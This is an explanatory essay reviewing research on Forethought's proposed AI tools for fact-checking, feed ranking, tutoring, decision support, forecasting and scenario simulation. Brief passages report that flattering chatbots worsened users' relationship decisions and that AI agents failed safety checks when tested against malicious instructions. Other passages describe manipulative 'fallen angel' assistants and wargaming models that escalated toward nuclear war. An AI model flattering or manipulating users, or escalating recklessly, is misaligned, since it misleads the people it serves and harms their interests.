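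People who delete a misleading post after being corrected may still post others. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a fact-checking note appeared on one of their posts. For comparison, they used similar posts with a proposed note that never became public. An account's first public note changed its number of original posts by an estimated −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). The estimated change in misleading posts was a rise of 3.8%, which could easily be chance.

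The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand published 10.2% more original posts after a note, perhaps out of defiance. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3%, though this increase is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The share of their posts that was misleading did not rise.

The results call for caution because an OpenAI model classified which posts were misleading, and the data omit accounts that X had suspended or that had since disappeared. The notes date from October 2022 to June 2024, before AI writers joined. A review, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), cites contrary research in which users posted less often after a note and put more thought into what they wrote. But Chuai and colleagues' estimate is precise enough to make a large average drop in posting unlikely, at least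 over four weeks.

Fact-checks on Facebook seem to have done more. In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025) worked with the news agency AFP for 18 months and compared stories that its fact-checkers checked with similar ones that they discussed but did not check. A published fact-check more than doubled the rate at which people deleted posts about the story. People whose posts had appeared in the checked stories were also less likely to share misinformation afterward.

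One possible reason for the difference is that Meta punishes falsehoods itself. According to Indicator, Meta labelled posts that fact-checkers rated false and used the rating to reduce future distribution, although it hasn't disclosed exactly how. A platform's penalty doesn't depend on how many users are honest. With p at 0.4, an automatic loss of more than 2.5 would make lying unprofitable even if no user cared about the truth. Such a penalty is the most direct way out of the low-honesty state in the model, but the platform has to be willing to impose it.

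X's notes also reduce what a false post can gain, but only a little because they arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that posts received 44.1% fewer likes after a note appeared, but only 13.3% fewer in total. If a note were there from the start and had the same proportional effect, a lie that somebody caught would lose 44% of its likes. If likes were the whole gain, the honest share needed at p = 0.4 would then fall from 50% to about 41%, so faster notes could help even if shame never works.

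### What if supporters don't mind?

In the model, all honest people can punish a liar, but a speaker mostly needs the approval of particular people. Suppose 70% of a country would turn against a politician who lied, but only 30% of that politician's own voters would. If nobody else would have voted for the politician anyway, h is effectively 0.3. With p at 0.4, the expected loss is 0.6, so the politician still gains by lying even though most people in the country hate it.

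Followers on X do seem to stay with accounts whose posts are fact-checked. Bobek and Pröllochs (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts around 3,516 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. Showing the note to the public changed daily follower growth by 0.01 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to +0.16. Small accounts may even benefit, since the 2025 review of Community Notes cites research in which they often gained followers after a note.

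Some of these followers may not have known about the lie. The median note took 16 hours to appear, while a post typically gets half its views within 80 minutes. A tool that warned people immediately might hurt liars more. Three weeks of data also can't rule out a slow loss of trust.

Even so, people who know about a falsehood often forgive it. Bobek and Pröllochs cite earlier experiments in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe a false claim but often didn't change how they felt about the person who made it, particularly in politics. They also cite surveys in which people said they would unfollow someone who spread misinformation, though apparently people don't always follow through.

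Many people don't particularly want their own side fact-checked. In an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans, *The Demand for Fact-Checking* (2021) found that fact-checking a newsletter that matched readers' politics did little to raise overall demand for it, although readers thought the checked version was more accurate. Demand rose among moderates but fell among people with strong ideological views, who are probably the supporters a partisan politician most needs to keep.

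This helps explain why the clearest improvements came from state legislators and mid-rank Italian politicians, who have more to fear from a bad story than famous politicians with devoted fans do. They get little press, so a single bad story makes up much of what people hear about them, and their careers may depend on party leaders or future employers as well as loyal voters.

It also makes some of Forethought's narrower starting points look better than a tracker for national politics. Forethought suggests selling assessments of companies' statements to financial firms that trade on them, and tracking how accurately the abstracts of scientific papers describe their results. An investor who believes a false sales forecast loses money, and a scientist who builds on a misleading abstract can waste a year. Both have reason to punish the speaker, whichever side the speaker is on. Since h only has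 to be high among the people a speaker needs to impress, a profession could become honest before the rest of society does.

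## How would personal assistants help people decide well?

People make bad decisions even when nobody has lied to them. Forethought gives three reasons: learning takes effort and attention is scarce, finding out what is going on takes time or money, and people under pressure act against their own values. So a company signs a contract without reading the fine print, or a government adopts a policy without working out how it will change incentives.

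The five "angels-on-the-shoulder" address these problems in different ways, but they are all meant to help users make choices they still approve of after thinking them over. Forethought calls this endorsement. Measuring it is slower than counting clicks because it requires giving users time to reflect and then asking them.

### Feeds that people don't regret

Social media feeds mostly show people whatever they are likely to click on, watch or reply to. Forethought wants recommender systems, the software that fills these feeds, to choose things users will enjoy now and still be glad to have seen weeks later. The software would collect candidates from accounts the user follows, a reading list, trending posts and well-rated pieces on subjects the user cares about, paying for access where necessary. It would then predict which ones the user will endorse.

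The best evidence for that prediction is a rating the user gives a few days later, but hardly anyone will fill in hundreds of those. Data on behaviour is plentiful but misleading, since people also spend time on things they later wish they hadn't seen. Forethought would use the ratings to interpret the behaviour. Suppose a user opens 1,000 items a month and later rates 30 of them. The software might find that long reading times go with good ratings for essays and bad ratings for quarrels, and apply that pattern to the other 970. Occasional interviews would cover what neither source reveals, such as that the user wants news about work only on weekdays.

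Forethought doesn't say how to turn the predictions into a ranking. One simple rule is to multiply the chance that the user opens an item by the chance that they endorse it afterwards. With invented numbers:

| Item | Chance of opening it | Chance of endorsing it later | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Essay about a hobby | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Three-hour documentary | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

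The product puts the essay first. A feed that maximises clicks would start with the quarrel, while one that ranks only by endorsement would start with the documentary, and the user would close the app.

A platform that sells one advert per opened item earns twice as much from the quarrel as from the essay, so it has little reason to switch. It also rewards creators who keep people on the site. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking what kind of post spreads, which gradually changes what everyone can read. This is a problem for one of Forethought's two routes to market, an add-on that filters existing feeds. Even if the platforms allowed it, the add-on would have to choose from posts that people wrote to suit the platform's algorithm. The other route is a new platform, which would start with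 few users and few posts.

Forethought hopes people will switch because, on reflection, they should prefer a feed that works for them. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* only partly supports this. It found that Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users, who presumably see the most adverts, preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

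### Do people value what they click on?

The algorithm on X often doesn't show users the political tweets they say they want. In February 2023, for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 users whether they wanted to see tweets like the first ten the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm picked more emotional tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked to those in the chronological feed. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from the tweets users said they valued most, it was less angry and less partisan, though it may also have contained more tweets that users already agreed with.

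Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with those expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated at 0.302 with posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.150 with posts the algorithm promoted. Replies may partly explain the difference, because X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. Only 149 participants supplied usable likes, reposts or replies, so the evidence for this explanation is limited, but it suggests that recommenders could improve by treating a like as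 better evidence of endorsement than a reply.

People are also better at describing what they want when they have some help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. Some then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, which topics belonged in it and which qualities made a post welcome or annoying. The others got similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one based on their first description, and 29% preferred the old one. Those who revised alone were split almost evenly between their old and new feeds. This is good evidence for Forethought's "occasional interviews", although participants judged the feeds straight away and might have felt differently a month later.

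Platforms have also begun to let users steer their recommendations. Instagram recommends videos based on interests that users declare in words, according to *CLEAR* (2026). One change to how it picks topics raised by 8.34% the number of declared interests for which users watched a matching video. But three seconds of viewing counted as watching, so the result doesn't show whether users were glad weeks later that they had watched. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a live test lasting several months in which AI-written control buttons alone increased clicks on the controls by 3.30% but did not significantly improve the feed. The feed improved only when an AI system also acted on users' requests.

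The largest trial of alternative feeds shows how small the benefits can be. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five AI-based rankings promoted constructive posts, posts that both parties would like, or reliable news. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100, and the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points. That reverses roughly two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarisation, but the effect on the researchers' full index was only 0.027 standard deviations. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations).

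*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, found an effect of similar size, about 2.1 points. So AI can change a feed in ways that affect people, and this needn't always reduce the time they spend on the platform. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, people spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, though less time on Facebook and Reddit. But the researchers chose what to promote. Forethought wants somebody to build a recommender trained on users' own later ratings, which might do more for well-being.

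An add-on could also have unintended effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a platform's campaign for a good cause that backfired because the recommender learned from people's reactions to it and became more engaging. A filter on top of Instagram would likewise feed its users' new behaviour back into Instagram's algorithm.

### Tutors, briefings and coaches

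Forethought's personalised learning system is for people who need to understand something but never get round to learning it. It would ask what the user wants to know and by when, map the subject, test what they already know and write a course to fill the gaps. It could then fit short lessons into the user's day and revise the course as they improved. It might also suggest a course if the user kept getting confused about the same thing at work.

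Forethought worries mainly about making all of this reliable, but a more basic danger is that students let the AI do the thinking. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. With an ordinary chatbot, their practice grades rose by 48%, but they later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had never had AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

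A well-designed AI tutor can teach very well. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 194 Harvard physics students to learn a topic in class or at home with an AI tutor. The AI group learned more than twice as much in less time, an effect of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. That is huge for education research, but it comes from a couple of lessons with motivated students, so it is little evidence about a tutor that someone uses for years.

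Deep briefing is for decisions that people make half-informed because research takes a lot of effort. The user would describe the decision, and the software would ask a few questions, read relevant emails and documents, and look up what happened in similar cases. It would work out who has a stake in the outcome, look for weaknesses in each option, and write a short brief with a confidence level for each point. The user could expand any part or change an assumption and rerun the analysis. Forethought wants the person to make the decision, partly because humanity could gradually lose control if people handed all their decisions to AI.

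A lot of what matters in a decision isn't written down. A model can give standard advice on buying a used car, but it may have no record that two colleagues haven't spoken since March. Written records are often messy too. ShellBench, launched in November 2026, tests AI agents on everyday tasks in workspaces full of emails, receipts, outdated records and sometimes malicious instructions. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model completed 62.5% of the tasks, and that 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. A brief is easier to check than an action because a person reads it before anything happens, but the reader can't easily tell whether the software overlooked an email.

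Reflection scaffolding would be an AI coach for people who have the facts but can't see their situation clearly. It would let the user do most of the talking, then ask a question, repeat something back or object. Someone deciding whether to move cities for a job might use it to separate what they want from what they think they should want. The coach would keep an encrypted psychological profile of the user on their own device, and would refer anyone in a crisis to expert help. Forethought points out that the people who would gain most, including officials and AI executives with fixed beliefs, may be the least likely to use it.

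Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain for *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-being*. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% later reported following its advice. After two to three weeks, they were no better off than people who had chatted with it casually. Cheng and colleagues' study of flattering chatbots found that discussing a personal conflict with one made people less willing to repair the relationship. A coach has to tell users things that may annoy them, even if they rate it lower as a result.

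### One angry email

A guardian angel would step in without being asked. Suppose Maria Ortiz, a project manager, is writing to a supplier at 11:40 p.m. with a client copied in. She has drafted, "You have been lying to us since March. We are cancelling the contract."

First the software gathers context, keeping as much of it as possible on Ortiz's device. It reads the draft and the recipient list, and finds that the two firms have worked together for six years, that a meeting with the supplier is scheduled for nine the next morning, and that a company rule allows only the legal department to cancel contracts.

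The risk detectors run next. One flags an accusation of dishonesty made in front of a third party, and another flags the cancellation. A third checks for signs that Ortiz is in no state to decide, such as the hour, a 14-hour working day and furious typing.

The software then has to choose how strongly to react. Forethought lists five levels: do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question, give an explicit warning with reasons or, if the user has agreed to it, alert somebody they trust. It gives no rule for choosing among them, but a reasonable one is to interrupt when

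chance of regret × cost of the mistake > cost of the interruption.

If there is a 60% chance that Ortiz will regret the email, and repairing the damage would take ten hours, the expected loss is six hours, so an explicit warning that takes a minute to read is clearly worth showing. If a slightly curt note to a colleague has a 2% chance of causing half an hour's trouble, the expected loss is 36 seconds, so the software should show nothing, or at most a faint cue.

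Ortiz sees a warning that mentions the company rule and the morning meeting. She can ask for a calmer version, hold the email until eight o'clock, send it to a colleague first, or send it as it is.

Twitter tried a crude version of this. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes an experiment that prompted users to think again when they were about to post something offensive. They deleted the draft 9% of the time and revised it 22% of the time, and users who got prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who didn't. Most people ignored the prompt, but it was generic, whereas Ortiz's warning gives her two facts she may have forgotten.

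The guardian angel would ask Ortiz a week later whether she was glad of the interruption, and use her answer to improve. Her answer would be incomplete, because if she never sent the email, she can't know whether it would have got the supplier to apologise.

### Why 97% isn't good enough

AI models can probably handle Ortiz's email, but it's less clear that they can handle every email. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on a stricter test that required them to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts.

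Someone who asks a chatbot a question needs the first figure, and can read the answer, notice if it looks odd and ask again. An always-on tool makes thousands of judgements that nobody requested or checks. If Ortiz writes 40 emails a day for 250 days a year, a tool that judges 97% of them correctly makes 300 mistakes a year, or more than one per working day.

The stricter figure matters because people behave differently when they trust a tool. Ortiz may get careless about late-night emails once the software has caught a few. If it then misses one that is nearly the same as one it caught last week, she could be worse off than if she had never installed it. A tool that always fails on one kind of email is less of a problem, because she can learn not to rely on it for those emails.

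These scores don't measure how often an email guard would make mistakes. A guard might do better, because visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers and Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had tripped up at least one model. It might also do worse, because predicting what Ortiz will regret is harder than counting mugs. The choice of model matters a lot. Of the 12 models that the researchers compared in detail, the weakest passed only 18.6% of families on the strict test, although each of the 12 could solve nearly all the families when given several chances. A guardian angel that runs constantly, on the user's own device for privacy, would probably have to use a smaller model than the best ones.

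Forethought accepts that people won't tolerate guardian angels until they are very reliable, and suggests building the parts now while waiting for better models. It also suggests starting where mistakes are expensive, such as large trades at a financial firm. A trader may not mind ten false alarms a week if one more alarm prevents a million-dollar loss.

### Would an ordinary chatbot do?

Forethought's case for dedicated tools is strongest for feeds and guardian angels. A chatbot normally responds only when asked, and a person writing a furious email doesn't stop to ask whether they should, so software has to be inside the email program to help. For the same reason, a recommender has to control the feed.

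Tutors, briefings and coaches are much closer to what chatbots already do. In the Turkish experiment, the same model did harm as a plain chatbot but little or none as a tutor with teachers' hints, which supports Forethought's idea of drawing on experts' methods. The Bluesky interviews show that asking the right questions can work better than a blank text box. But a chatbot company could copy either method in a few weeks. Forethought also hopes that dedicated tools will gather context that users wouldn't think to mention. That advantage is shrinking, because people already give general-purpose agents access to their email and files.

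That leaves what Forethought calls retrospective measurement, which means judging a tool by what users think of it after careful reflection. Chatbot companies could do this too, and they have far more users to ask, but they might learn that they should make a product people use less. A small company with paying subscribers has less to lose by acting on such a finding. For tutoring and briefing, though, persuading the big companies to adopt better methods will probably help more people than competing with them.

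### Helping or steering?

Forethought wants these tools to inform people and help them act as they want to, and distinguishes them from "fallen angels", which would constrain or manipulate people's choices. A user's later approval isn't enough to show which kind a tool is. If an assistant talks Ortiz out of leaving her job and then keeps telling her how wise she was to stay, she may well rate it highly. It would be better to also ask whether she would approve of how it changed her mind if she could see exactly what it did.

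What users endorse can also conflict with what is good for everyone else. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the feed with added news reduced polarisation more than the average ranking did, by 0.044 standard deviations, but it made users' experiences worse by 0.068. A recommender that served only its users might drop the news. Forethought admits that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but is inclined to think it better overall if people decide well by their own standards. That seems right for a tool that people install on their own phones, since few would keep one that served somebody else's goals.

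Forethought suggests giving a workplace assistant the organisation's handbook and its reviews of past mistakes, which would help it catch errors like Ortiz's cancellation. But if her employer installs the assistant, it could also report to her manager that she was angry at 11:40 p.m. Ortiz should be the one to choose the "trusted party" for the highest level of warning, because that choice determines whether the assistant is used to advise her or to supervise her.

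## How would the tools improve forecasts, scenarios and political analysis?

People who have honest sources and think calmly can still misjudge what is coming. Forethought worries that society is heading into a world of advanced AI without knowing where the likely branch points are or what its options will be at each one, which makes serious mistakes more likely. AI may also advance faster than people can follow. And people may fail to notice "gradual disempowerment", in which they hand tasks and decisions to AI one by one until they have little say in what happens. Somebody has to track the overall trend to notice this, because no single step looks alarming.

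Another threat, which already exists, is that some groups can profit from other people's ignorance. Intelligence agencies and large companies can pay analysts to work out what others are up to, while a lot of news coverage leaves out what a politician or a company stands to gain. Profiting this way would be harder if many people had the same good analysis and knew that everyone else had it too.

Forethought sketches three tools for forecasting and analysis. Ambient superforecasting would estimate what will probably happen, scenario planning on tap would explore what might happen and what it depends on, and automated OSINT (open-source intelligence) would work out what is happening now. Forecasting is by far the best tested of the three. As of late 2026, AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about the next few months. They are much less proven on questions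 about how AI itself will develop, the questions Forethought most wants answered.

### From a vague question to a probability

Superforecasters, a name given by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Hiring a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Forethought wants forecasts of the same quality to be as easy to get as search results.

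In Forethought's example, a user asks, "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" Nobody could score an answer to that, so the software first suggests more precise versions, a step called operationalisation. These might include whether a British company will have one of the ten best models on a named leaderboard in December 2028, or whether British AI companies will raise more money in 2028 than in 2026. The user picks the versions closest to what they want to know.

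How the tool interprets a question can matter more than the forecast. For example, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The chance of a British top-ten model might be 90% if DeepMind counts as British, and perhaps 10% if it doesn't. A tool that chose one interpretation without saying so could answer a different question from the one the user meant. Forethought therefore wants the tool to explain how its answer might differ from what the user had in mind.

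Suppose the user leaves DeepMind out. The software looks for similar past cases (a reference class) and finds that independent British companies had a top-ten model in 2 of the last 20 quarterly rankings, a base rate of 10%. It then searches for anything that makes this case unusual, such as a new national computing centre or a founder who is moving to California, and raises the estimate to 14%. (These numbers are invented.) The user sees the 14%, the main reasons for it, what would change it, and a warning if the software has a poor record on such questions.

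A basic version of this takes little more than a good prompt. Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs tournaments for AI systems, tells its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. It also tells them to favour the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The strongest competitors do more. One, from the startup Cassi, splits the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning.

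Writing the questions may be harder for AI than answering them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* in April 2026 that models still assumed data that didn't exist and wrote ambiguous criteria. More recently, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, got 254 usable questions from a mostly automatic process. But some of those questions, such as the ones on company earnings and official statistics, relied heavily on a template, and there is no template for "How good will UK AI be?"

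### How good are AI forecasts?

The best-known comparison with people is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It converts the Brier score B, described earlier, into an index on which guessing scores 50 and perfect foresight 100:

index = 100 × (1 − √B).

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't, which is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

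The superforecasters and the AI systems didn't answer the same questions, though. The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, while AI systems answer new questions every round. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute warned in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

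Half the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the current price or crowd estimate, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting this number unchanged would score about 71 on these questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that, and none was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above guessing. This matters for ambient superforecasting because most people's questions have no market price to copy.

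Two other comparisons avoid some of these problems. In Metaculus's tournaments, the bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time, and the professionals' forecasts stay hidden. Wang and colleagues barred their AI agents from prediction-market sites, then compared their forecasts with the prices on the betting site Polymarket.

| Test | Questions | Result |
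|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, overall | 578 for superforecasters, others for AI | Superforecasters 68.9, best AI 68.8 |
| ForecastBench, market questions | 57 for superforecasters, others for AI | Superforecasters 75.6, best AI 76.6 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | The same 99 for both | Professionals ahead by 1.25 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 54 with a Polymarket price | Best three agents slightly ahead of the market |

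None of these gaps is large enough to show who is better, but it is clearer that the professionals' lead over the bots has shrunk. Metaculus's professionals beat the bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, their lead was down to 0.26, which chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

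Wang and colleagues' result is the most relevant to Forethought's tool, since their agents matched the market without seeing it. The number of pages an agent read was a far better predictor of how much it gained from research than how well it forecast without research. This suggests that some systems could improve just by reading more. But 54 questions is a small sample, and on about a quarter of the full set of 287, the agents did worse than if they had answered 50%.

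A startup that builds a specialised forecasting system may not stay ahead of general models for long. Alexander puts models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, estimates that good scaffolding is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. Builders who want to add something lasting might do better to work on turning vague questions into good ones.

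### Tests that give away the answer

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test forecasters on past events and ask what they would have predicted beforehand. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the answer can leak to a model. The outcome may be in its training data, as with the winner of the 2022 World Cup, or the model may find it when searching the web.

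Search engines let users ask for pages from before a given date, but later information often gets through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes an audit of Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 41% of them, at least one page directly revealed the answer, often because someone had updated an old page or because a sidebar showed newer headlines. The model's Brier score was 0.24 with leak-free documents, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Leaky documents improved the score to 0.10, so a test that includes them can make a poor forecaster look very good.

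The order of search results can reveal later events even when the articles themselves predate them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" among articles from before 2020, which ranks US-related results highly although the date only became famous with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses an earlier claim that AI had caught up with superforecasters, which rested on just two rounds of questions that had already resolved. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of their search results, so the narrow win (0.108 against 0.111) is weak evidence.

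A better method is to limit the agents to information from before a cutoff date. Wang and colleagues gave their agents about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026. They also let the agents search the live web, but a separate model, which was not shown the question, checked each page for later information and withheld 16% of them. A stricter recheck of about 3,000 pages found that 0.5% contained later information the first check had missed.

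Research still improves forecasts once the leaks are closed. It helped all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, and eight of the nine smaller models that Ye and colleagues tested with a frozen archive of Reddit posts. But when the archive held only speculation about an event, reading it made the forecasts worse. Ye and colleagues favoured events with strong evidence in the archive, so their average gain is probably larger than a user would get on a random question.

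### Why new kinds of events are hardest

Base rates are least useful for events unlike anything in the past, and Forethought concedes that these include some of the most important ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six somewhat older models 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search. Famous events were no harder than obscure ones for most of the models when their training data could cover the events, but were harder when the events came later. Presumably the models had been recalling the famous events from training, which doesn't help with forecasting new ones.

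Forecasts have been worst on AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. One such miss would prove little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander lists many others. Some experts don't think forecasts of AI progress have a special problem.

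The advice to favour the status quo may be part of the explanation. It is sensible for most questions, but it fails when change is speeding up. If a field used to take four years to reach each milestone and now takes one, a forecaster who relies on the past decade will predict each milestone too late. A tool that everyone trusts because it forecasts elections and interest rates well could then make society more complacent about AI.

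The sketch's example question, "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?", also has a longer horizon than most of the evidence. Metaculus's spring questions resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment notes that the resolved questions on ForecastBench lean towards short horizons. Forethought proposes that the tool warn users when its record is weak, which would help if the warning were prominent. For this question, the warning should probably come before the number.

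### Simulated actors and a game master

A minister who learns that an event has a 30% chance of happening still has to decide what to do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. Organisations often hold scenario-planning workshops to work this out, but these are slow and take a lot of experts' time. Forethought wants to automate them.

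Suppose a government is considering a law that would require companies to get a licence before training very large AI models. An official describes the plan, and the software prompts the official for missing details, such as when the law would take effect. The official can choose a date or have the software try several. The software then lists the important actors, such as two AI companies, a regulator, an opposition party and a neighbouring country that wants investment, along with background forces such as the price of chips.

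A language model plays each actor, as a person would in a role-playing game. In the first simulated month, one company applies for a licence, the other threatens to leave, and the neighbour offers the second company a tax break. Another model, the "game master", then determines the results, including whether the government backs down. The actors see the results and make their next moves.

The software simulates the same two years hundreds of times and looks for patterns. It might report that the law survives in 60% of runs, but rarely when the second company leaves before the regulator has issued any licences. That early departure is a hinge point, and the official can ask what happens if the law includes a six-month grace period.

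Repeating the simulation corrects for luck, but it can't correct the game master's mistakes. Suppose a real government would back down 30% of the time, but the game master has it back down 50% of the time. With n runs, the expected squared error in the reported share is

(0.5 − 0.3)² + (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ n.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. The typical error is 20.6 percentage points with 100 runs and 20.0 with 10,000. The official gets a more precise estimate that is still wrong by about as much, and may trust it more because of the extra decimal places.

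Small biases also build up over a long story. If the law has a 70% chance of surviving each of four crises, it survives them all 24% of the time. If the game master uses 80% instead, the law survives in 41% of the simulated stories.

Using models from several companies as game masters should help, but only partly, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, the correlation between different models' errors rose from 0.42 on older events to 0.62 on events after the cutoff. Some of this must be because certain questions are hard for every model, and four of the six models came from one company, but agreement among game masters is still weak evidence that they are right.

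### Do simulated actors behave like real ones?

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, the most direct test so far, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four geopolitical simulations that American MBA students had already played, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time, which is close to the models' second-round results.

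The test can't show that the models played badly, because the students weren't heads of state and another class might have disagreed with these students just as much. The second round also had only 45 decisions. The drop is still a bad sign for a tool that simulates two years one month at a time, because each new decision depends on the earlier ones. The models also explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation and used little adversarial reasoning, so they could be poor stand-ins for a ruthless leader.

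Earlier models had nearly the opposite fault. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame in which five models, playing eight countries, were all prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear war. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Those models were also easily swayed by the scenario's wording and couldn't convincingly adapt to different kinds of opponents. So whether a simulation forecasts war may depend on the year its model was released.

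Replaying history is also an imperfect way to test simulations. WarAgent, which features in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), has AI agents replay the two world wars, but every model's training data include how those wars ended, so leakage is a problem here too. Forethought suggests using models whose training data stop at a historical date. Even then, if a simulation of 1914 leads to a world war in 40% of runs, nobody can tell whether 40% was right, because 1914 happened only once.

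According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute gets around this by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on as many times as they like. They can then compare an AI's predictions with the full range of outcomes. A bad score would be a clear warning, but a good one wouldn't validate a simulation of Taiwan, because the real world doesn't have a game's explicit rules.

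Such tests matter because AI has been worse at "what if" questions than at ordinary forecasts. The institute found this about a year before Alexander wrote, and the experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on "what if" questions. Part of the difficulty is telling causation from correlation. If governments introduce AI licences because accidents are already rising, licences and accidents will be correlated even if the licences prevent some accidents. To learn what a licensing law would change, an official has to compare worlds that differ only in that law.

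Even an unvalidated simulator could be useful as a source of ideas. Forethought points out that scenario planning has always been more about stretching people's thinking than about predicting. Harford worries that much of the benefit comes from experts and decision-makers thinking through the possibilities together. Someone who only reads the software's summary misses that, so it may be better to use the tool as part of a workshop than as a replacement for one.

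### One tool or two?

A reader of Forethought's forum post suggested merging the two tools so that forecasts feed into scenarios. Forethought had already written that good forecasts would improve the game master's rulings, and that a forecasting system could run scenarios to explore unprecedented situations.

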